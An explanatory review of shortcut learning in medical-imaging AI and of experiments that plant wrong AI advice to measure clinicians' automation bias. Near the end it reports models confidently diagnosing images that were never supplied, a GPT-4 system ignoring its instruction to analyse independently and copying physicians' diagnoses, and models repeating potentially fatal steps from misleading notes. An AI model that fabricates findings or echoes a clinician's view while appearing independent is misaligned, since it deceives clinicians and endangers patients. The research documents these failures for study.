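A model trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. A network could tell every time whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only when they went back and looked at the images that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

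### Treatments, scanners and patients as cues

Some shortcuts come from treatment the patient has already received. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is often treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a well-known type of chest X-ray network whose AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test images and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

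The network performed worst on patients without a chest drain. Detection matters most for these patients, because those with a drain are already being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Skin photographs carry a similar risk. If dermatologists draw around worrying moles before photographing them, a model can use the ink as a cue for melanoma.

Models for COVID-19 had the same weakness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that very few of the many models built during the pandemic did well in real clinical tests. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues showed that chest X-ray models could exploit confounding factors, which are associated with both the image and the diagnosis, instead of signs of the disease, as *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* recounts. If a dataset takes its COVID-19 images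 from one group of hospitals and its comparison images from another, a network can get nearly every label right by recognising the hospitals.

The most thorough early audit, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's health system, 3% of which showed a fracture. A network trained on the images detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Networks could also identify the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and, less reliably, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

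To test whether the fracture network used such facts, the researchers paired each X-ray with a fracture with a new comparison X-ray without one, taken from as similar a patient as possible, so that age, for example, could no longer help separate the two groups.

| How the researchers chose the patients without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
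| Also matched on scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

After full matching, the network did no better than guessing, so it had probably learned very little about what a broken hip looks like. Matching only on age and sex, as many studies do, would not have revealed this.

The team also applied the test to an Australian hip fracture network built by Gale and colleagues, but its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. Gale's team had about twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12%, and better labels. They also cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at a much higher resolution. The Australian records contained fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding, but a drop from 0.99 to chance would still have been easy to detect.

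A patient's own characteristics can be shortcuts too. Networks can estimate age, sex and body size from a chest X-ray. *RoentMod* gives the example of an enlarged heart, which is more common in older people. A network that learned to raise its score for older patients could miss an enlarged heart in a young one. Other shortcuts can also contribute to differences in accuracy between groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) investigated why networks detected pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other. Chest drains were not equally common in men and women, and when the researchers balanced the data for drains, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

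### Beer, beans and knees

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire tried to train a network to predict from a knee X-ray alone whether a person avoided beer, or whether they avoided refried beans, which should be impossible. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how they used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection whose participants had also answered questions about their diet.

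A simple, standard type of network partly succeeded at predicting from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the study used more than 25,000 X-rays. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. An AUC of 0.73 means that, given one person who avoids beer and one who does not, the network would rank them correctly 73% of the time. That is too weak to be useful, but not far below the hip fracture network's 0.78.

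New Hampshire Public Radio's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024) explains how the network probably predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays. The network could identify a person's race and sex, the city where the X-ray was taken and the model of the scanner, all of which are associated with diet. ZME Science gives figures of 98.7% for predicting sex, 98.2% for the clinical site and 92.1% for race. The beer predictions were better than chance and reflected something true about the people in the collection, but the network had not learned how beer affects knees, and the researchers did not conclude that it does.

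Hill and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts, for example by evening out differences between sites and scanner manufacturers. This had little effect because the networks learned other patterns. They could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. The team cautioned that a network that can learn to recognise a scanner does not necessarily use that information when it is trained for another task.

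The experiment is persuasive because its result is implausible. If the label had been "this knee will get worse within four years", the same network with the same AUC could have passed for a medical discovery. Many researchers make that kind of prediction from the same X-rays. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a systematic review of 33 studies, found that 97% trained their models on the Osteoarthritis Initiative and only 27% tested them on outside data. Models that predicted structural damage had a median AUC of 0.78. Arthritis is visible in knees, so these models may well be detecting real signs of disease, but most of the studies did not run the outside test that would help show whether they are.

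### What each kind of audit can miss

External validation, the standard defence against shortcuts, tests a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. It can expose shortcuts specific to one hospital, such as Mount Sinai's inverted images, but not those found everywhere. Doctors in every country treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that detects drains could pass external validation and still miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated. Zech and colleagues also warned of this, noting that such models might generalise well but have little clinical use. A poor external result doesn't necessarily mean that a model relied on a shortcut, since the new hospital may have sicker patients or label its images differently.

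Masking is a more direct method, in which the auditor covers the part of the image that should matter and checks whether the model still works. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) did this with chest X-rays from a Spanish collection. A network trained on whole images detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.86 with the lungs blacked out, and 0.47 when it had only the lungs. The outline of a blacked-out lung could be a clue, so the team also trained networks on images with a rectangle around the lungs removed. For fluid, the AUC was still at least 0.85. A radiology resident who examined 35 masked images of diseased patients found the disease in two.

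The resident's result rules out ordinary signs of disease being plainly visible outside the mask. But masking can also give false reassurance. In photographs of the back of the eye, Sourget and colleagues found that covering the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, lowered the network's performance nearly to chance, as it should for a sound network. Yet when they enlarged the masks for only one group of images, healthy or diseased, the results changed sharply. This suggests that the network was responding to the size of the disc, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Because the shortcut was in the same region as the real signs of disease, covering that region could not show which of them the network relied on.

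Heat maps have the same limitation. On the eye photographs, the heat map correctly highlighted the optic disc but could not show whether the network was responding only to the disc's size. Heat maps are better at finding discrete objects that a person can recognise. They led Zech and colleagues to the metal token, and in Sourget's study they showed that the network used pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart. A faint pattern of scanner noise across the whole image would not stand out as clearly. Experiments on clinicians have separately tested whether heat maps help them notice wrong predictions.

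Training a model to predict an implausible control label, such as beer drinking, shows how much non-medical information a set of images contains. This takes little effort and requires no theory about which shortcut to look for, but as the Dartmouth team said, it cannot show that a particular diagnostic model uses that information. Matching, as in the hip fracture audit, can show this, but only for recorded variables. It also leaves fewer images to test on; Badgeley and colleagues could keep only about 415 of their 5,970 test images.

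Subgroup tests compare a model's performance across kinds of patient or image. They depend on good records, and the drain shortcut stayed hidden until a radiologist labelled the drains by hand. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital databases do not record many of the subtle differences in image quality that affect a network. Software can search automatically for groups on which a model performs badly. In the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a simple program sorted the pneumothorax images into clusters, and drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. The program found nothing as clear in a set of bone X-rays.

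A performance gap between subgroups does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may seem worse for one demographic group only because that group has more of the diseases that are hard to detect. Its remedy is to test every group on the same mix of findings. A model that passes one audit can also fail another. Matching did not affect the Australian hip fracture network, but the network detected only 90.0% of subtle fractures, compared with 98.1% of all fractures.

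### Whether newer models still fail

Most of these networks are small and old by current standards. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of images that turns each new image into a list of numbers. Other teams then build diagnostic tools that use those numbers. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in the foundation model can spread to every tool built from it.

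Pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, has the most systematic audits. Hospitals stain and scan tissue slightly differently, which leaves detectable differences between their images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested whether ten models represent an image as more similar to others of the same tissue or cancer type, or to others from the same hospital. Only one model grouped images more by biology than by hospital, and only slightly. When diagnostic tools built on these models got a cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse it with other cancers from the same hospital.

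*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) adds that the medical centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from all but one of the ten models. It also describes a later comparison by Kömen and colleagues of 20 models, whose robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. None was fully robust, but models with more training data did better. Correcting for differences in staining and between batches helped, but could not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

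*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (July 2026) came closer to showing that these signatures do harm. It planted a shortcut in the data used to train a simple classifier on each of 20 foundation models, by making the hospital an increasingly good guide to the diagnosis. The more a model's numbers reflected biology rather than the hospital, the less performance it lost. The link was weaker on images from new hospitals, where other differences also matter. Newer pathology models still carry the hospital's signature, but some are much less vulnerable than others, and a buyer could measure this before building on them.

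Models that combine images with language can take a further shortcut, because the question may give away the answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, audited eight systems with public weights, five of which take both an image and a question. The test had 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite, so a system that uses the image well should change its answer.

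One medical system, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the right answer changed and 13.6% when it did not, so its changes had little to do with the disease. The other three used the image, but changed only about half of their correct answers when they should have. They may have relied on a shortcut, but a system that reads X-rays poorly would also get many of the new images wrong.

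Accuracy scores alone would have hidden much of this. A language model that received only the question scored 55.3%, higher than both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On a subset where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, higher than all three systems that used the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems' confidence was also no higher when a correct answer depended on the diseased area than when it did not, so a clinician could not have used it to tell which correct answers depended on that area.

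The largest commercial models had similar trouble. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini on questions from six image benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images. On average the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. In a separate test with no benchmark answers to guess, models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, its answers often included heart attacks and melanoma.

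Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model on the text of a chest X-ray benchmark. Without any images, it ranked first on held-out questions and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. This is more a failure of the benchmark than of the four commercial models, which date from 2025 and may use X-rays well when they have them. We can infer little from this result about how their successors read images, but a high score on such a benchmark is not evidence that a model can read X-rays. Missing images are also a practical danger, since a failed upload could produce a confident diagnosis instead of an error message.

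### When a shortcut is real information

One can reasonably object to calling all of these cues faults. Patients X-rayed on portable machines are often sicker, and a priority order often reflects a doctor's suspicion. A doctor who knew these facts would use them, so it seems odd to forbid a model to do the same if the aim is to predict disease.

The objection has some merit for a system that works alone. Badgeley and colleagues accept that such a model can benefit from patient and hospital variables, whether or not anyone knows it is using them. In their data, the hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image network.

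But such information depends on how the hospital works. Suppose 40% of patients scanned on the portable machine have pneumonia and 10% of the others do. A model that detects only which machine was used and gives risks of 40% and 10% is perfectly calibrated. Then the hospital starts using portable machines for everyone with a cough, to keep infectious patients out of the corridors, and the true rate among portable scans falls to 15%. The model still gives them all 40%. Pneumonia itself has not changed, so a real sign of it in the lung would still help identify it. The staff who bought the extra machines had no reason to think they were affecting a diagnostic tool.

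Even if practice never changes, the cue may be of little use to the doctor receiving the advice. A doctor who ordered a portable scan already knows that the patient was too ill to move. If the model's score is high only because the scan was portable, the doctor learns nothing from it and may count the same evidence twice.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that combined the image network's score with patient and hospital variables as if they were independent. Adding the score raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.90. A model trained on all the inputs together, which could account for their overlap, reached 0.91. The image therefore adds a little information. Hospital records are patchy, and the image may convey something like body size more accurately than they do. But a gain from 0.87 to 0.90 is far less than a clinician would expect from a network that seemed to detect fractures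 on its own with an AUC of 0.78.

The chest drain is a worse shortcut than the portable scanner. Its link to collapsed lungs is real and holds across hospitals, but it is useless for diagnosis because clinicians insert the drain only after diagnosing the collapse. The systematic review of knee studies found a milder version of this problem. Models that predicted knee surgery had the highest median AUC, 0.87, but whether someone has surgery depends partly on access to care. A clinician who read that prediction as a measure of joint damage could underestimate the damage in patients who cannot get an operation.

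### Signals that no expert can see

Most of the successful audits relied on someone who knew what the disease looks like. A radiologist noticed the missing drains, Sourget and colleagues knew which part of the image to cover, and a metal token obviously had nothing to do with pneumonia. When a model appears to detect something that no expert can see, much of this help is unavailable, because nobody knows which region to mask or whether a heat map shows a discovery or a mistake.

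Clinicians also lose their usual reason to suspect the model, because a radiologist's normal reading is weak evidence against a pattern that no radiologist could see. A shortcut can therefore look like superhuman ability. Networks detected disease in X-ray images from which the lungs had been removed, which a radiology resident could almost never do. A language model that was given no images beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark. A reader who didn't know how the tests were set up could easily have taken both results as signs of extraordinary perception.

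Some signals that people cannot see in an image are real. For example, the networks trained on knee X-rays could distinguish men from women, and the participants' records confirmed the results. Hill concluded that "the burden of proof just goes way up" for new patterns, and the audits suggest what that proof would involve.

Models that infer a tumour's genetics from a scan or a microscope slide need auditing for shortcuts. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* warns that a model might respond to a surgical clip, writing on the image or the noise of a particular scanner, and calls independent validation at several centres the minimum standard. *Towards Trustworthy Biological Alignment in TabPFN-Probed Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) audited whether five pathology models contain information about which genes are active in a piece of tissue. Predictions were much better with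 the real labels than with randomly shuffled ones. This rules out luck but not shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks any link between the label and the hospital.

The team therefore made comparisons within single tissue sections, where differences between patients and hospitals cannot help the model. Some of the signal remained, which is good evidence that part of it is biological. The team could not cleanly estimate how much of the original performance came from shortcuts, because the comparisons used unequal amounts of surrounding tissue.

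An auditor can quickly run a similar check on a model that detects a weak heart from an ECG. The auditor would compare patients of the same age and sex, from the same ward and the same type of machine, and use ultrasound to see whether the model still separates weak hearts from healthy ones. A model that predicts breast cancer from a normal mammogram needs the same comparison, because it might score well partly by recognising clinics that treat women at high risk. To rule that out, researchers would have to match women by clinic, machine, age and year of screening, then wait years to see which of them developed cancer.

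## Experiments that plant errors in the advice clinicians receive

A hospital that installs an imperfect model usually relies on clinicians to catch its mistakes. To test whether clinicians do, researchers give them written cases, scans or recordings together with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong. This lets the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong and in which cases.

Researchers compare clinicians' accuracy on wrongly advised cases with either their unaided accuracy or their accuracy on correctly advised cases. The first comparison shows whether the clinicians would have done better without the system. The second usually shows a larger drop, because good advice raises accuracy. Suppose clinicians are right 70% of the time alone, 80% with good advice and 55% with bad advice. Their accuracy drops by 15 points in the first comparison and 25 in the second.

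Psychologists call it automation bias when people give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. A clinician can follow a wrong suggestion without showing this bias. If a system is right 95% of the time and a clinician 80%, following the system is sensible even though it will occasionally lead to an error. The evidence for automation bias is stronger when a clinician follows advice that conflicts with facts in the record.

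### How far wrong advice sways clinicians

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments, on 457 clinicians in 13 American states. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants (The Hospitalist). Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and, as HealthDay (2023) reported, judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the cases came without AI advice and served as a baseline.

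In some of the other cases, the researchers used a systematically biased model, which relied on an irrelevant feature, as the shortcut models did. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions.

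The drops were much larger in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, though they were measured against performance with correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

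| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate accuracy over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they misread about a fifth of the mammograms with a correct suggestion and at least three quarters of those with a wrong one.

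Experience protected clinicians more in some other studies. In the 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, including some where an AI system had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI system and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

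Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a larger study that Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI system that explained its reasoning in plain language. When the system was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets the results to mean that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence.

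Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough on its own to protect physicians from errors in a model's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's answers. The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

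Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group given accurate advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed-advice group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Half of the flawed-advice group's cases came with accurate advice, so the loss on the other half was probably about twice the average. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, notes that the trial cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone took it.

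### A planted error and the facts that could expose it

Bihorac, a physician who teaches medical AI, retells one of the cases with planted errors from the trial's supplement. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse as the day went on. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system blocks the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI advice was that she had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles.

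Both diseases can cause weakness and difficulty swallowing, so a hurried doctor might find the suggestion plausible. But the antibodies are strong evidence for myasthenia gravis and do not support a diagnosis of ALS. Drooping eyelids and weakness that builds through the day also fit myasthenia gravis much better, since ALS usually spares the muscles around the eyes and gets worse over months. A doctor who compared the patient's record with what each disease would be expected to cause could have rejected the advice in a minute or two. The difference matters greatly to the patient because myasthenia gravis is usually treatable and ALS is usually fatal.

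The advice also cited the results of an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, but the record the physicians had contained no such test. Anyone who looked for it would have found that part of the evidence for ALS didn't exist, even without knowing much about either disease.

A clinician has no such fact when a prediction cannot be verified. Suppose researchers planted a false report that an ECG model had detected a weakly pumping heart. A cardiologist could study the same tracing and find nothing that contradicted the report. Experience would also help less, if Xu is right that experts resist bad advice by checking it against what they know. The cardiologist would have to decide what to do from the model's track record and the cost of an ultrasound. Most planted-error experiments therefore measure how often clinicians fail to use a check that was available to them.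 They provide less evidence on whether clinicians should follow a prediction they cannot check.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

A clinician who can't check a prediction in advance may still notice over time that patients' outcomes don't match the predictions. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 people, recruited online, who said they were doctors. In two experiments, each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

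The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and didn't work for either in the second. After the last patient, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
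| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices helped hide the error. At the average treatment rates, a doctor would have seen about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and only 14 of the others. The label seemed to predict recovery because the doctor had given the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. To detect the error, a doctor would have needed to compare only patients who had received the same treatment.

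Even that comparison might have been inconclusive, because a doctor following the average pattern treated only about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other. In groups that small, identical observed recovery rates are compatible with a true difference of 20 percentage points. A doctor who assumed that someone had validated the labels therefore had no strong reason to abandon them. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the classification might have been appropriate deference rather than a failure to learn, given an unfamiliar disease and no other information.

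The doctors' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average doctor left about 25 patients untreated. If the drug had deserved a rating of 50, only about five of them would have recovered, but about 18 did. The doctors still rated the drug at roughly 57 on average. They seem to have paid attention to the treated patients who recovered and given too little weight to the untreated ones who did too.

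It is less clear that AI caused this result, because neither experiment included a group whose labels came from a person. An earlier study by the same team also found a similar pattern among members of the public. In the first experiment, the doctors' attitudes towards AI had no detectable effect on whom they treated. Still, the result casts doubt on the hope that individual doctors will learn from experience which unverifiable predictions to trust. In a hospital, the outcomes would arrive months apart and mixed with everything else that happens to patients.

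### Error rates in experiments and in hospitals

In the mammogram experiment, nearly a third of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and Qazi's flawed-advice group received wrong recommendations in half of the cases. A hospital that knew its system failed this often would be unlikely to keep it, so the average loss in an experiment cannot be used to estimate the loss in practice.

If each standard prediction adds 4.4 points of accuracy and each biased one removes 11.3, as Jabbour's figures suggest, the two effects cancel when roughly 28% of the predictions are biased. Below that share, clinicians would be more accurate on average with the model than without it, though the patients harmed might all belong to one group, such as the very old.

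This correction assumes that a wrong prediction does the same damage however rare it is, but a rare one may do more. A radiologist who has seen 500 correct suggestions in a row has less reason to scrutinise the next one than a volunteer who has just noticed three mistakes. An hour-long experiment can't reproduce months of good performance, although Dratsch and colleagues tried to by making the first ten suggestions correct.

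*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models have used fixed written cases. A real doctor could ask the woman with drooping eyelids another question, order the missing electromyogram or call a neurologist, and on a ward a mistake might be corrected the next morning. On the other hand, participants in experiments don't have other patients waiting. Some experiments have been closer to practice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2025), physicians in a simulated intensive care unit examined a mannequin and prescribed treatment for six sepsis patients, with AI recommendations that were sometimes unsafe.

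No patient was harmed in these experiments, and researchers could not ethically plant dangerous errors in real care. The results therefore show how wrong advice changes clinicians' answers, but not how often it injures patients.

### Explanations and accuracy ratings

Explanations did not help the clinicians in Jabbour's study recover from the drop in accuracy, although many people had expected that clinicians who could see why a model made a prediction would spot a bad reason. About half of the participants saw explanations in the form of heat maps of the patients' chest X-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Few participants would have been radiologists, so some may not have recognised a highlighted bone as a warning sign.

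Explanations can also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a type of heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which explanations did help clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The review also found a few studies that linked over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. An explanation is probably most useful when it contains a claim the clinician can check. The nonexistent electromyogram mentioned in an explanation gave the physicians a second way to catch the error, whereas a coloured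 patch on an X-ray contains no definite claim to check.

Another approach is to warn clinicians which advice is doubtful, for instance by having other AI models rate each piece. This would work best if the models make different mistakes. An error that a researcher writes into one model's answer would be easy to catch because the other models don't share it. But models that learned from similar data may share a natural error, and could then all rate it highly. The physician would also have no independent way to check the ratings. Before relying on them, a hospital would need to test them on errors that models actually make. Hiding the predictions that a system rates as unreliable avoids the need for a warning but leaves the clinician without advice on those cases.

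Physicians may also find it hard to judge the advice for themselves, in which case asking them to decide whether to trust it helps little. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), ten physicians in Japan had to decide, as an extra step, whether to trust the system, and ten others did not. The first group diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly and the second 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. The first group judged correctly whether to trust the system 61.5% of the time. They diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when that judgment was right and 20.8% when it was wrong.

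Any remedy that makes clinicians more suspicious of AI advice also has a drawback, because they already underuse good advice in some settings. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists mostly kept their own answer even when it was wrong and the AI system's was right.

### Committing to a judgment first

A clinician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the advice has at least considered the evidence independently. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether answering first helps people notice that a system is malfunctioning. Their 48 participants, more than a third of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that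 the AI system was 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the system's, and could then change it.

Accuracy with the system's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the system was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer there was an override. Participants who committed to an answer before seeing the system's overrode it 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the opposite. Groups of 24 are too small to conclude that judging first is harmful, but it clearly didn't stop participants from following wrong advice.

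The initial answers of participants who judged first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, even though the sound and image in the last block came from different recordings, so their hearing was not at fault. But they became less confident in those answers, and many switched to the system's wrong answer. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

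Counting how often the physician and the system disagreed could have revealed the breakdown. Suppose a physician is right about 80% of the recordings, and the physician and the system err independently. If the system were 96% accurate, the two would disagree on about two recordings in ten. At its actual accuracy, they would disagree on about three in ten in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and eight in the last. This rise would show that something had changed, even if nobody knew who was right in any single case. Software could keep this count across a whole hospital, but only if clinicians record their judgments before they see the advice. Judging first might therefore help a hospital monitor a system even if it doesn't improve individual decisions. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect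 malfunctions.

In a trial of a system that was usually right, overall accuracy differed little between physicians who saw the system's analysis before giving their own and those who saw it afterwards. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. The system compared its own analysis with the physician's and commented on both. Physicians who saw the system's analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before seeing the system's analysis and 82% afterwards, and the difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first group did 8.9 points better.

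In Xu's study, people, even physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. More deference would help in Everett's trial, where the system alone did at least as well as the physicians it assisted, but would hurt with a worse system. Xu's finding doesn't explain why participants in Schlicker's study overrode a failing system more often when they saw its advice first. The best order may depend on the system, the task and how many errors clinicians expect, and no trial has yet varied all three.

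### When the clinician's opinion steers the model

Letting the clinician go first creates another problem if the model sees what the clinician wrote. Everett and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that the system seemed to be copying the physicians. The system's own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the 29 cases in which it had seen the physician's answers, and in 3% of the 29 cases in which it had not. The trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, quotes the instruction the system failed to follow, which was to complete an independent analysis before considering the physician's input.

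A doctor who receives such a list may take it as confirmation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctor is 60% sure of a diagnosis. An independent model might name the same disease 80% of the time when the doctor is right and 10% of the time when the doctor is wrong. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability to 92%. A model that has seen the doctor's answer might repeat it 90% of the time when the doctor is right and 60% of the time when the doctor is wrong. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability to only 69%, although the doctor would see the same reassuring answer on the screen in both situations. Disagreement from the second model would lower the probability to 27%, so the doctor should take it seriously.

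*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how clinicians' notes affect AI diagnoses, using 61 published cases and 21 versions and settings of eight models. Each model received the case alone, then with an expert's notes, then with misleading notes that left out the correct diagnosis. The expert's notes made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, though some of that gain probably came from copying, since the notes contained the answer. The misleading notes made the models 5.4 points less likely to include it on average, but the effect varied widely. GPT-4o, the model in Everett's trial, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely dropped.

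The models also repeated dangerous suggestions from the misleading notes. Expert clinicians had graded the next steps recommended in those notes by how much harm they could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could have led to a patient's death. Among newer models, GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11.1%. Even with the newer models, a doctor who proposed a potentially fatal step could have received what looked like independent agreement.

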